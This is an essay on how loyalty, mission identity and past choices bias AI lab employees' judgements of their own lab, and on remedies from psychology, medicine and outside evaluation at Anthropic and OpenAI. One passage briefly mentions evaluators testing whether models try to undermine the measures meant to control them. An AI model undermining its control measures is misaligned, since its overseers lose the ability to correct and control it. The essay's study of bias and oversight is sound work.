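Sociologists who study new and controversial religious movements have argued for decades about how to weigh the word of people who left a close-knit group against the word of those who stayed. AI labs raise a similar question, although a lab is not a religion and its former employees can often find similar work elsewhere. These scholars often call a leaver who turns against the group an apostate. The British sociologist Bryan Wilson thought apostates tended to vilify people who had been close to them. He noted that the press likes stories in which the leaver appears as a victim and reveals the movement's secrets, and thought apostates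 perhaps got more attention than they deserved. Kent and Swanson (2017) report that Wilson wanted researchers and courts to avoid apostates' evidence altogether.

Kent and Swanson tested this advice on two important court cases in which former members opposed current ones. They found that most of what the former members said was credible, and that current members often lied. Two cases are too few to show how often either group tells the truth, and people defending their movement in court may be more willing to lie than they would be in conversation. But the cases show that ignoring former members can mean discarding accurate testimony and keeping false testimony. Kent and Swanson recommend examining both sides closely.

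Leavers' accounts can also be used for something other than facts. Aled Thomas, in *Insider Knowledge*, cites James Beckford, who studied former members of the Unification Church, thought their accounts "could not serve simply as factual resources", and interpreted them instead. A former employee's essay can likewise be good evidence of how she now understands her years at the lab, even if she has some of the events wrong.

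The scholars in this dispute have interests of their own. The Church of Scientology, for example, asked one of them for an expert opinion on whether apostates are reliable. His opinion could still be right, but the request is a reason to check it as carefully as he thought apostates' accounts should be checked.

How someone left also affects what she is likely to say afterwards. *The Politics of Religious Apostasy*, a 1998 volume edited by the sociologist David Bromley, is about people who leave a highly controversial movement and take up roles in other organisations as its public opponents. Bromley contrasted them with defectors and whistle-blowers. Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of anti-cult groups, describes one type of exit in his scheme, in which leavers accept responsibility for going. They tried to fit in and couldn't, they negotiate a departure that limits the damage to both sides,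 and people expect them to express some regret. Someone who left this way has a reason to blame herself, while a public opponent has a reason to blame the organisation.

A leaver's new friends may affect her account too. Bitter Winter reports that among former members of New Acropolis, an organisation that teaches philosophy, 90 per cent of those who had been in contact with anti-cult groups considered it a cult, compared with 10.3 per cent of the others. Bitter Winter takes this as a sign that the anti-cult movement is central to producing apostates. But people who already thought they had escaped from a cult may have looked for groups that would help them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to know what the former members thought before the contact. The same is true of lab employees who resign and then become popular with campaigners.

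Wilson's description doesn't fit some former lab employees well. Zarkesh wrote about his own motivated reasoning instead of presenting himself as a victim, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. A former employee who mainly wanted to justify leaving would have had good reason to claim the opposite, or at least to leave this out. Ruth's friend can therefore trust Coxon's statement more than his warnings about the future, which were his reason for resigning.

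The friend should also listen for facts on which people with opposite stakes agree. Suppose one of Ruth's former colleagues, who now campaigns against the lab, says that the manager's summary of the tests left out a bad result, and Ruth reluctantly confirms it. The former colleague also admits that the team ran the tests well, though this doesn't help his campaign. Both claims are probably true, because each was acknowledged by someone who would have preferred to say something else. Ruth and the former colleague may still disagree about whether the manager left the result out on purpose, and on that question the friend still has to weigh her loyalty against his grievance.

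## Whether employees can correct their own judgement

Ruth's friend can only guess how far Ruth's stakes have influenced her. Ruth might hope to do better, since she can review how she formed her opinion and change it if she finds a fault. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) lists the conditions for such a correction that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994. A person must be aware of the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and mental energy to adjust her answer.

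Ruth can easily notice her loyalty to colleagues, because she knows who her friends are. But she may not want to correct for it, because trusting people she has worked with for years seems decent to her. Some of that trust is also deserved, and she would have to know how much in order to correct for the rest.

Mission identity is harder to notice, because wanting AI to go well doesn't feel like a bias. An engineer who guards against greed and office friendships may never think to check whether her wish to be useful leads her to see the lab as useful.

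Ruth probably knows that she cares what the safety community thinks of her. But that community includes both admirers and critics of her job, so she may not know which way this biases her. If she wrongly assumes that the admirers have influenced her more, her correction will make the bias worse.

An employee can at least work out which way her past choices bias her, since someone who joined a lab and stayed has a reason to think well of it. Adjusting for that bias is harder, because many of the judgements she would have to correct are years old. She remembers deciding that a safety review was adequate, but not which reports she skimmed, so she can't weigh them again.

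### Noticing bias in oneself

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how prone they and the average American were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. People rated themselves as less biased. In another of their studies, people compared themselves with their peers on good and bad character traits, then read that most people flatter themselves in such comparisons. A large majority of those who had rated themselves as better than average said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

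The samples were small, ranging from 24 to 91 people, but the main result has held up. A team repeated the work in 2021 with 45 students in Hong Kong and two American samples of 303 and 621 people, and all three groups thought they were less biased than others. In the largest group, the gap was 1.8 points on a nine-point scale. After reading that people tend to flatter themselves, 82 per cent of that group still denied that they had done so in their own ratings. Some of them were no doubt right, because many people are more considerate than average. FORRT's register lists the replication as mixed, apparently because participants also thought they were less prone than others to ordinary failings such as procrastination, a result Pronin and colleagues had not found.

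The students in Hong Kong were taking a course in social psychology and already knew about research on biases, so lab employees who have read a lot about cognitive bias shouldn't assume this has cured them of it. Intelligence doesn't seem to help either. In 2012, Richard West and colleagues found no sign that more intelligent people have a smaller bias blind spot.

One explanation is that people look inward for their own biases and find nothing, but judge other people's biases by how those people behave. Drake Thomas freely listed his other biases, but he was looking inward when he reported that he had not noticed his equity influencing him. Kenyon and Beaulac point out that someone can know she is prone to a bias and still believe, each time she checks, that she is not showing it now. Ruth may agree that friendship biases testers and still think that this bad result really was odd. She will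 sometimes be right, which makes it harder to break the habit of thinking so.

She could learn more by examining her own behaviour as an outsider would. If she went through her last forty test results and found that she had rechecked most of the bad ones and hardly any of the good ones, she would have evidence of a bias she had not noticed through introspection.

Ruth could also keep a record of her predictions, though it could not cover whether the lab does good. A lab researcher wrote on a forum that typical lab employees often underestimate both how fast AI capabilities will improve and how alarming alignment failures will be. Someone replied that many people outside the labs also underestimate capabilities, so working at a lab may not be the cause. After a few years of writing down predictions, Ruth would see which way she tends to be wrong and roughly by how much, which Wilson and Brekke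 thought a person had to know to correct her judgement.

### Correcting too much

In the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Wilson and Brekke's summary of experiments in which researchers drew people's attention to a possible bias. Some people removed the bias, some adjusted too little, some adjusted too much and some didn't adjust at all.

Several of the experiments were about priming, in which an idea from an earlier task affects a later judgement. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, 83 students did a task that made them think of certain character traits, then, in what seemed an unrelated task, judged a person who had behaved both well and badly. Students who were reminded of the first task shifted their judgement away from those traits, while the others shifted theirs towards them. Other researchers have failed to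 reproduce some well-known priming effects, so this is fairly weak evidence that people overcorrect.

*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) studied a bias more like Ruth's, the tendency to be persuaded by people one likes. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The speaker had previously worked at the rival University of Michigan, and in an interview he had either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's. In the second experiment, some of the 56 students had good reason to read carefully because the exams might start the following year. Whether these students liked the speaker made little difference to their ratings of the exams, which averaged 9.0 on a scale from −16 to 16 if he had praised them and 8.4 if he had insulted them.

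The researchers asked half the students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. The careful readers had almost no bias to remove, but they adjusted as much as the others. Across both kinds of reader, students who made this effort rated the exams at 11.6 if the speaker had insulted them and only 9.3 if he had praised them. With only about seven students in each condition, the experiment shows that overcorrection can happen, but not how common it is.

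During the study, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's previously unbeaten team. Asking students to set their feelings aside had no effect on those tested after the match, whom the researchers analysed separately. Petty and colleagues suspected that these students disliked the speaker intensely and may have thought their dislike was justified. A lab employee who despises a rival's chief executive might ignore a request to be fair for the same reason, and so might a campaigner who despises every lab's chief executive.

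Suppose the evidence Ruth has seen justifies a 50 per cent probability that her lab does good, but her stakes have raised her estimate to 60 per cent. She suspects this and lowers her estimate.

| Percentage points Ruth subtracts | Her new estimate | Remaining error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10 |
| 5 | 55% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 10 |
| 30 | 30% | 20 |

A correction improves Ruth's estimate only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of her bias. If she subtracts 30 points because she has just read a persuasive essay about motivated reasoning, her estimate will be twice as far off as before, though she will probably feel more objective.

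She could protect herself by correcting only part of the way. Let b be the size of the bias and s the typical error in her guesses about it (strictly, the standard deviation). If her guesses are right on average, the fraction of each guess that she should subtract is:

best fraction = b² / (b² + s²)

If the bias is 10 points and her guesses of it typically miss by 20, the best fraction to subtract is one-fifth. Subtracting a fifth of each guess would lower her typical error from 10 points to about 9, whereas subtracting the whole guess would raise it to 20. Ruth can't calculate the fraction exactly, because she would need to know b, which she is trying to find out. But the formula shows that someone with only a vague idea of her bias should make a small correction, and that it won't help much.

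### Remedies that psychologists have tested

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People normally find the study that supports their view more convincing. Asking them to be as fair as a judge or juror made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

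Ruth can ask herself whether she would have examined a good test result as closely as she did the bad one. If she is honest, she will answer no, and she can then check the good results with the same care. She could also imagine working for a rival, with the opposite incentives, though she would have to guess what she would think in that position.

Kenyon and Beaulac believe that the most effective remedy for bias in general is to think through alternatives. The experiments they cite for this date from 1982 to 2002, before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. They also think people rarely manage to do this on their own. In an experiment, someone prompts the participant, but an employee has to remember to look for alternatives and then come up with plausible ones that she would rather not believe.

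Employees who try to argue against their own view and find it hard can end up more convinced of it. In a 2002 experiment by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, people who struggled to list ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. If Ruth tries to list ten ways her lab might be doing harm and gets stuck after three, she may conclude that the case against it is weak, so she would do better to ask a critic for more.

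Even asking oneself "Am I being fair?" can strengthen a bias, because the person can repeat the same biased reasoning and become surer that she has been fair. So Ruth's friend should not trust her more just because she says she has thought hard about her biases. He could ask what she has changed her mind about as a result.

Another approach, self-affirmation, is based on the idea that people resist evidence when it threatens their sense of being good and competent, so they should resist less if they first think about some other source of self-respect. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that people who had done this were more persuaded by evidence against their own views on capital punishment. This approach sounds well suited to Ruth, who would find it easier to admit that she had wasted five years if she also thought of herself as a good mother or a good violinist.

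Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) later brought together work by several research teams that had used various forms of self-affirmation to try to change political attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracies and opinions of news sources. The teams consistently found little effect. Self-affirmation could still work for people who have more of their self-respect at stake than most voters do, but anyone relying on it would first need new evidence that it does.

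Paying people to be accurate has worked better in politics. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent. When they instead rewarded people for identifying headlines that their political allies would like, accuracy fell. Lab employees receive some of both kinds of reward, since a tester's career depends on getting tests right, but she also gets on better with her friends at work if they like her conclusions.

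But wanting to be accurate is often not enough. According to Kenyon and Beaulac, getting people to value accuracy did little to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one had expected what happened. People who want to be accurate may only think harder, and their thinking can be biased too. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment in which a pleasant mood led people to judge an advertised product more favourably, whether or not they had a reason to think about it carefully. The careful thinkers did so because they had thought of more good things about it. A bonus for accuracy could similarly encourage Ruth to find more reasons why her friends' release was safe.

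None of these experiments asked people to judge their own employer. When Ruth judges a particular test or report, the most promising remedy is to consider the opposite, because she can easily imagine the opposite result. This is much harder to do for the lab as a whole, because she would have to imagine several years of different evidence.

### Carlsmith's safeguards

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith worried that a company could be something of an echo chamber and that people absorb the opinions around them. It reassured him that he had already published many of his core views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people with a variety of perspectives. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares fall, though this would protect him only against the influence of money.

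Because he has published his views, he can check later whether they have changed. In the same post, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and he said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. If he writes in three years' time that the risk is 1 per cent, the post will remind him that he once put it at 10 per cent or more.

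He won't be able to tell from the record why his views changed. He declined to promise that they would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. This is sensible, since he was joining partly to learn, and someone who has decided in advance not to be persuaded can't learn much. But it means he can't treat agreeing with his colleagues as a warning sign in itself. He could write down what changed his mind and see whether it persuades people who never joined the company, although some of what he learns will be confidential.

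People can also become defensive about views they have published. If Anthropic turns out to be safer than he expected, he may be slow to admit it because so many people have read his warnings. He hoped to let his views evolve "without defensiveness or attachment". That is a good intention, but it doesn't give him a way to do it.

He had also heard complaints about groupthink at Anthropic, and planned to judge them once he could observe the culture up close. He would have better information by then, but he would also have colleagues he liked, so it would be worth asking an outsider who knew him well whether he had started to sound different.

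### Friends outside the lab

Unlike the other remedies, close friends outside the lab can reduce the amount of bias Ruth has to correct. If she has people to spend her weekends with whatever she decides about her job, she has less to lose by thinking badly of the lab. A sister who never thinks about AI may help more with this than a safety researcher.

A safety researcher can tell Ruth more about AI and is less likely to share her colleagues' mistakes, but Ruth may then start shaping her opinions to please the researcher. The forum writer who described lab employees' wrong predictions thought that the forum's users had distorted views too, in roughly the opposite direction, and advised people to spend time in both places and try to correct for both distortions.

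Another participant was wary of this advice, because people easily see themselves as the sensible centre if they haven't decided beforehand where the extremes are. If one of Ruth's friends thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent and another thinks it is 99, 50 per cent will feel balanced to her because of whom she happens to know. The first writer replied that they didn't favour always taking the middle position, and would not divide their time equally between the religious and atheists. So Ruth still has to judge which group reasons better, and her stakes can affect that judgement too.

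An employee also has to keep listening to her outside friends. She could have dinner with them every week and privately dismiss everything they say about her lab. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger that a person with access to secret intelligence keeps wondering what others would advise if they knew what he knows, finds this exhausting, and eventually stops learning from them. Ellsberg thought it took two or three years to discover how much the secret reports left out or got wrong. He was describing government officials, and from memory, but most of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than two years, so if lab employees take as long, most of them have yet to discover the limits of their own inside information.

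### Reasons to leave, written in advance

An employee could also write down, before she has much to defend, what would make her leave. Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, which he could check fairly easily. He also said that if he came to think working at Anthropic was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and go, but a strong stake could prevent him from ever reaching that conclusion. He thought it possible that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race on its own, and a reader asked him what conditions would make that a good idea. It would be useful for any employee to write down an answer to that question.

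Suppose Ruth writes in her first month that she will resign if the lab releases a model that has failed a certain safety test. She has set this standard before she has friends on the release team, and if she gives a copy to someone outside the lab, she can't quietly forget it. Kenyon and Beaulac favour this sort of remedy because it relies more on arrangements a person makes beforehand than on her judgement when she is most biased.

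But Ruth knew less in her first month than she will know later. If the lab releases a model that failed the test because the test was faulty, she should probably stay, although a person making excuses would also say that the test was faulty. She could have the condition trigger a review, in which she must explain any exception to two people she named in advance, at least one of whom thinks poorly of the lab.

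A written list can create its own bias. Ruth may choose conditions so extreme that the lab will never meet them, and then feel reassured every year that it hasn't. She may also watch for the events on her list and miss a gradual change like the one Zoë Hitzig described at OpenAI.

### Time away

Shaya Zarkesh saw how motivated his reasoning had been only after he left Anthropic, but by then he had a resignation to justify. Three months' leave would put Ruth among different people without giving her a resignation to justify. She would still have her friends, shares and job to return to, so she would not become a neutral observer. She would also fall behind on what the lab was doing, and if she spent the time with its critics, she might exchange one set of social pressures for another.

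She could still use the time to find out how much the people around her affect her opinion. Before going, she would write down how likely she thinks it is that the lab does good, and why. She would do the same on her last day away and a month after her return. If her estimate fell while she was away and recovered when she came back, and she had learned nothing new that could explain either change, the most likely cause would be the people around her. She would then know roughly how large the effect was, but she would still have to decide which estimate to believe.

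## What employers and outsiders can do about non-financial stakes

Although Ruth can't help liking her colleagues, her lab can choose who reviews the tests on a release they worked on. People in medicine have debated similar arrangements for more than thirty years, because the doctors who write treatment guidelines and review one another's research also have friends, reputations and causes they support.

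### The dispute in medicine

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a lifelong smoker in a case against Imperial Tobacco. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts worked for free. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to their research. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with this case and argues against the judge's reasoning.

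They accept that beliefs and ambitions shape research, but would call an interest a conflict only if it passes three tests. First, a person could in theory get rid of it, as a scientist can sell her shares but can't undo her training. Second, it biases judgement in a predictable direction. The desire for fame fails this test because a scientist can pursue it on either side of a dispute. Third, its influence can spread far beyond one person, as when tobacco companies distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke.

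Their best evidence that a broader definition does harm comes from the US Food and Drug Administration. An analysis of experts whom the agency had kept off advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest" found that every exclusion led to a decision favouring industry. The agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug. A lab could misuse such a rule in the same way. If it barred people with strong opinions about the company from a safety review, managers might exclude critics while overlooking the strong opinions of admirers.

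Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) reply in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* that the harm from non-financial interests is not smaller just because researchers have studied it less. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers sacrificed the health of African-American men to satisfy their curiosity about untreated syphilis. Financial and non-financial interests are also hard to separate, since a drug company that pays a doctor to speak also flatters her by treating her as an expert. Even if friendships and shares needed different remedies, both could still create conflicts of interest.

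The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bero and Grundy count personal relationships as possible conflicts of interest, because people predictably help their friends and an employer can reassign duties to prevent this. Universities, for example, commonly bar people from supervising their spouses. On this view, Ruth's loyalty to the release team is a conflict of interest, while her sense of serving the mission is part of who she is.

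Bero and Grundy worry less about personal commitments than about financial interests, partly because scientists' commitments differ and so don't bias a whole field in the same direction. A lab that hires people for their devotion to its mission gives thousands of employees a similar reason to think well of it. That looks more like the tobacco industry's influence on research than like one scientist's attachment to a theory, even if nobody is paying for the opinion.

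### How journals and guideline bodies act

Grundy, Mayes and colleagues (2020), in *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand*, collected everything described as a non-financial conflict of interest in 99 articles, 20 policies and interviews with 16 people. They sorted the results into personal, relational, socio-political, professional, intellectual and material interests. The list included grief for a dead pet, exercising a lot and "fulfillment of a desire to do good". It also included selling books and accepting meals from industry, which are financial interests.

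They found four worries behind the label: that people with strong beliefs will ignore contrary evidence, that people who have taken a public position won't retreat from it, that specialists see only what their own experience has taught them, and that personal relationships make committees unfair. One interviewee described "gangs" of frequent collaborators who voted as a bloc. Grundy and colleagues argue that these problems need different solutions. A panel made up entirely of surgeons needs other kinds of doctors, which it won't get by having each surgeon declare a preference for surgery. Grundy and Bero co-wrote both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

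Most people who write about the subject agree with Wiersma. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) examined 206 publications and found that 96 per cent treated competing non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. In about three-quarters of those, the writers wanted the interests managed. But 45 per cent of the 206 were editorials, letters and other opinion pieces, and the reviewers acknowledge that their search could have missed sceptics who avoid the term. The percentages reflect medical writers' opinions, which are a poor guide to how much harm these interests do.

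Journals have been slower to act. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2016 to 2021 in which only about half of medical journals required authors to disclose non-financial interests. The most widely used disclosure form has twelve items about money and one for everything else. In a sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 per cent disclosed financial interests and 4 per cent disclosed non-financial ones. The paper also warns that the evidence on how non-financial interests affect research comes mostly from a few observational studies, whose results have rarely been replicated. Medicine therefore has no proven system for labs to copy, though it has tried several tools for longer than they have.

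### Disclosure and divestment

An employer can try to change Ruth's views, make it safer for her to voice them, or make decisions depend less on them. Disclosure doesn't reliably do any of these. If Ruth writes at the top of a test report that she is friends with the release team, her views probably won't change, and her manager won't know how much to adjust for the friendship.

Disclosure may even make a tester less careful. Bauer and colleagues describe a concern about moral licensing, in which people who have declared an interest feel less need to check themselves for bias. They also note that people can disclose only the influences they are aware of, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that people are aware of few. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues add that making people reveal sensitive information can lead them to censor themselves. A tester who has to declare her doubts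 about the company's mission may keep them to herself.

A lab would do better to ask employees about facts it can check, such as whether they worked on a release or recruited anyone on the team, than to ask how strongly they identify with the mission. Employees can only guess how strongly they identify with it, and at a company that hires for commitment, they know which answer their manager would like.

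Divestment is the standard remedy for shares. Once an employee sells them, their price makes no difference to her. Friendships have no comparable remedy. If the lab ordered Ruth to stop having lunch with the release team, she would still be fond of them and would probably resent the lab. Her self-image is even harder to give up. To stop thinking of herself as someone who is helping, she would have to conclude that she isn't, and the lab wants her unbiased opinion on whether she is.

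### Recusal

Recusal, or standing aside from a decision, can work well when the concern is loyalty to particular colleagues, because a large lab has testers who have never met the release team. But it works badly for devotion to the mission, because excluding everyone who cares about the mission would remove most of the people who understand the tests, and those who remained would still have jobs and friends at the lab.

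Recusal could apply to many people if it followed definitions used in medicine. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2015 study of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, quotes a code that counts a clear opinion reached through one's own research as a personal interest, along with a public statement that could look prejudicial. By that standard, Carlsmith, Zarkesh and every prominent critic of the labs would have something to declare. The underlying problem, Bauer and colleagues report, is that the people with the fewest non-financial conflicts probably also know the least about the subject.

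A calculation shows when excluding Ruth would help. Suppose she and others estimate the risk of a release in percentage points. Each has a bias, which pushes every estimate the same way, and a random error, which varies from one estimate to the next. The typical total error is:

total error = √(bias² + random error²)

With invented numbers, and random errors that are unrelated to one another:

| Who makes the estimate | Bias | Random error | Total error |
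|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 too low | 10 | 14 |
| An outsider with no stake who knows less | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The average of Ruth and that outsider | 5 too low | 11 | 12 |
| The average of Ruth and an equally expert critic | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Adding the outsider improves the estimate, but replacing Ruth with the outsider makes it worse. The critic in the last row overestimates the risk by exactly as much as Ruth underestimates it, which a lab could not arrange in practice. But a critic whose bias only partly offsets hers could still be more useful than a neutral person who doesn't understand the tests.

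Bero and Grundy recommend something similar for panels that award research grants. The panels would include members with contrasting opinions, ask each for a written account of how their background might influence them, and publish a summary with the decisions. Members with relevant financial conflicts would still have to leave the room.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses partial recusal. According to Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues, a reviewer who helped write a study may not decide whether to include that study or judge how reliable it is, but can work on the rest of the review. Ruth's lab could similarly let her explain how she ran the tests and what went wrong, and have someone else rate how serious the bad result was. Her opinion of the release wouldn't change, but the decision would depend on it less.

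Partial recusal doesn't help in judging whether the lab makes the world better, because everyone at the company has a stake in the answer.

### Rotation

A lab could also move its testers to a different team every year. They would have less time to grow loyal to any one team, and more of the people reviewing old decisions would have had no part in them. Unlike recusal, this might change what people believe, since newcomers would be forming opinions of tests they had never defended. It is mildly encouraging that the Californian banks recognised more bad loans after their executives left, though the new executives had other reasons to do so.

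A tester who has spent three years with one team knows which of its results to distrust. When the company rotates her elsewhere in the company, her replacement will have to learn this, probably from the team itself. Such a rotation also doesn't change Ruth's devotion to the mission, and she can still have lunch with her old colleagues.

A lab could find out whether rotation works by randomly choosing which testers to move. A year later, it could ask both groups to rate how serious the same old results look. If those who moved rated their former team's failures as more serious than those who stayed did, that would suggest loyalty had affected the ratings. But those who moved might also have forgotten details that made the failures look less worrying.

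### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began a month later with six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

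These terms help with the case of the manager who left a bad result out of her summary, because METR's staff can look for the original. They also give Ruth someone outside her team to talk to. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

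OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that their access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

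Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

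The approval list matters a great deal for non-financial stakes, because an employee who keeps quiet in case her colleagues find out is unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company first. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Outside reviewers have been willing to contradict a lab. In May 2026, before any of its staff had desks at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report on the automation of AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers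 to such questions.

It is harder to predict whether METR will be as blunt after a year in the same office. Its evaluators will make friends at Anthropic. Some may come to see themselves as the people who made embedded evaluation work, which would give them a stake in reporting that it works. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo had also worked with OpenAI before the pilot. That gives its staff useful experience as well as relationships to protect.

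Most of the safeguards concern money. METR takes none from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's protocols, which include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period can stop an assessor from taking a job at the lab straight after reviewing it, but it doesn't stop her from forming friendships there during the review.

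Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. His company sells security services, but Anthropic's ratio of nearly nine hundred employees to each evaluator supports his objection.

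Rotating the evaluators would limit their friendships with company staff, but they would keep leaving soon after they learned where to look. METR could instead keep a second team outside the company, send it the same evidence without the first team's conclusions, and publish both verdicts. If the inside team became steadily more favourable than the outside team, the cause could be either loyalty or inside knowledge, so the inside team would have to say what it knew that the outside team didn't.

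Evaluators can correct mistaken beliefs if people find their reports convincing, but the labs still decide what to release. Transluce plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which should show whether OpenAI acts on bad results.

### Asking staff in private

The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with their staff. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and confidential reporting lines all protect employees who speak. They help Ruth if she is keeping quiet about a reckless release, but not if she has explained the bad result away to herself.

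Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised employees a way to report possible breaches anonymously. An employee has to recognise a breach before she can report it. She may also be easy to identify in a small team, where perhaps only three people have seen the result she describes.

Survey researchers have a partial solution to that fear, called randomised response. Each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads she answers yes, and if it lands tails she answers truthfully, so a yes proves nothing about any one person. The lab can still estimate how many people have doubts:

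share with doubts = 2 × share answering yes − 1

If 60 per cent of employees answer yes to "Do you think we released this model too early?", about 20 per cent really think so. With 400 replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 if everyone had answered directly and honestly. A lab can use this estimate to distinguish a few doubters from a great many, but not to detect small changes from year to year.

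A lab could also ask all its staff the same question, with a randomly chosen half answering under their names and the other half anonymously. If 90 per cent of the named group and 70 per cent of the anonymous group called a release careful, the 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of self-censorship. The 70 per cent could still be wrong, because loyalty, a misleading summary or other influences can distort sincere opinions. Someone outside the company would need to run the survey and publish the result, because managers could otherwise ask the question in whatever way produced the most agreement.

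### Rules fixed in advance

A lab can also decide what it will do before it knows whom the decision will hurt. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made the release of more dangerous models conditional on stronger safeguards and committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards were not ready. If a model fails a test and the rule requires a pause, the testers' fondness for the people who built it doesn't affect the decision, as long as the testers report the failure and the company follows the rule.

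Anthropic has changed such rules more than once. In 2023 it promised to define the safety level ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had published thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but hadn't flagged it on the main page listing past versions.

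In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when they were close behind. Its argument may still be sound, and a company that has learned more about its rivals should be free to change its mind. To tell whether Anthropic learned something or just found its promise inconvenient, a reader can ask what it knew in 2026 that it could not have foreseen when it made the promise.

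The change shows that the commitment bound Anthropic only as long as its leaders agreed with it, so the decision still depended on what they believed. The risk reports Anthropic now publishes rely even more on judgement, because the company has to argue in them that the danger is acceptable, and METR found part of the February report's argument inadequate. Still, the change doesn't show that Anthropic will never hold back, since it later delayed a big training run when no rule required it to.

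Some critics of private evaluators want governments to set the rules instead, which would prevent people with friends at the company from changing them. Legislators also have allies and past statements to defend, but they are less likely to have personal ties to the release team.

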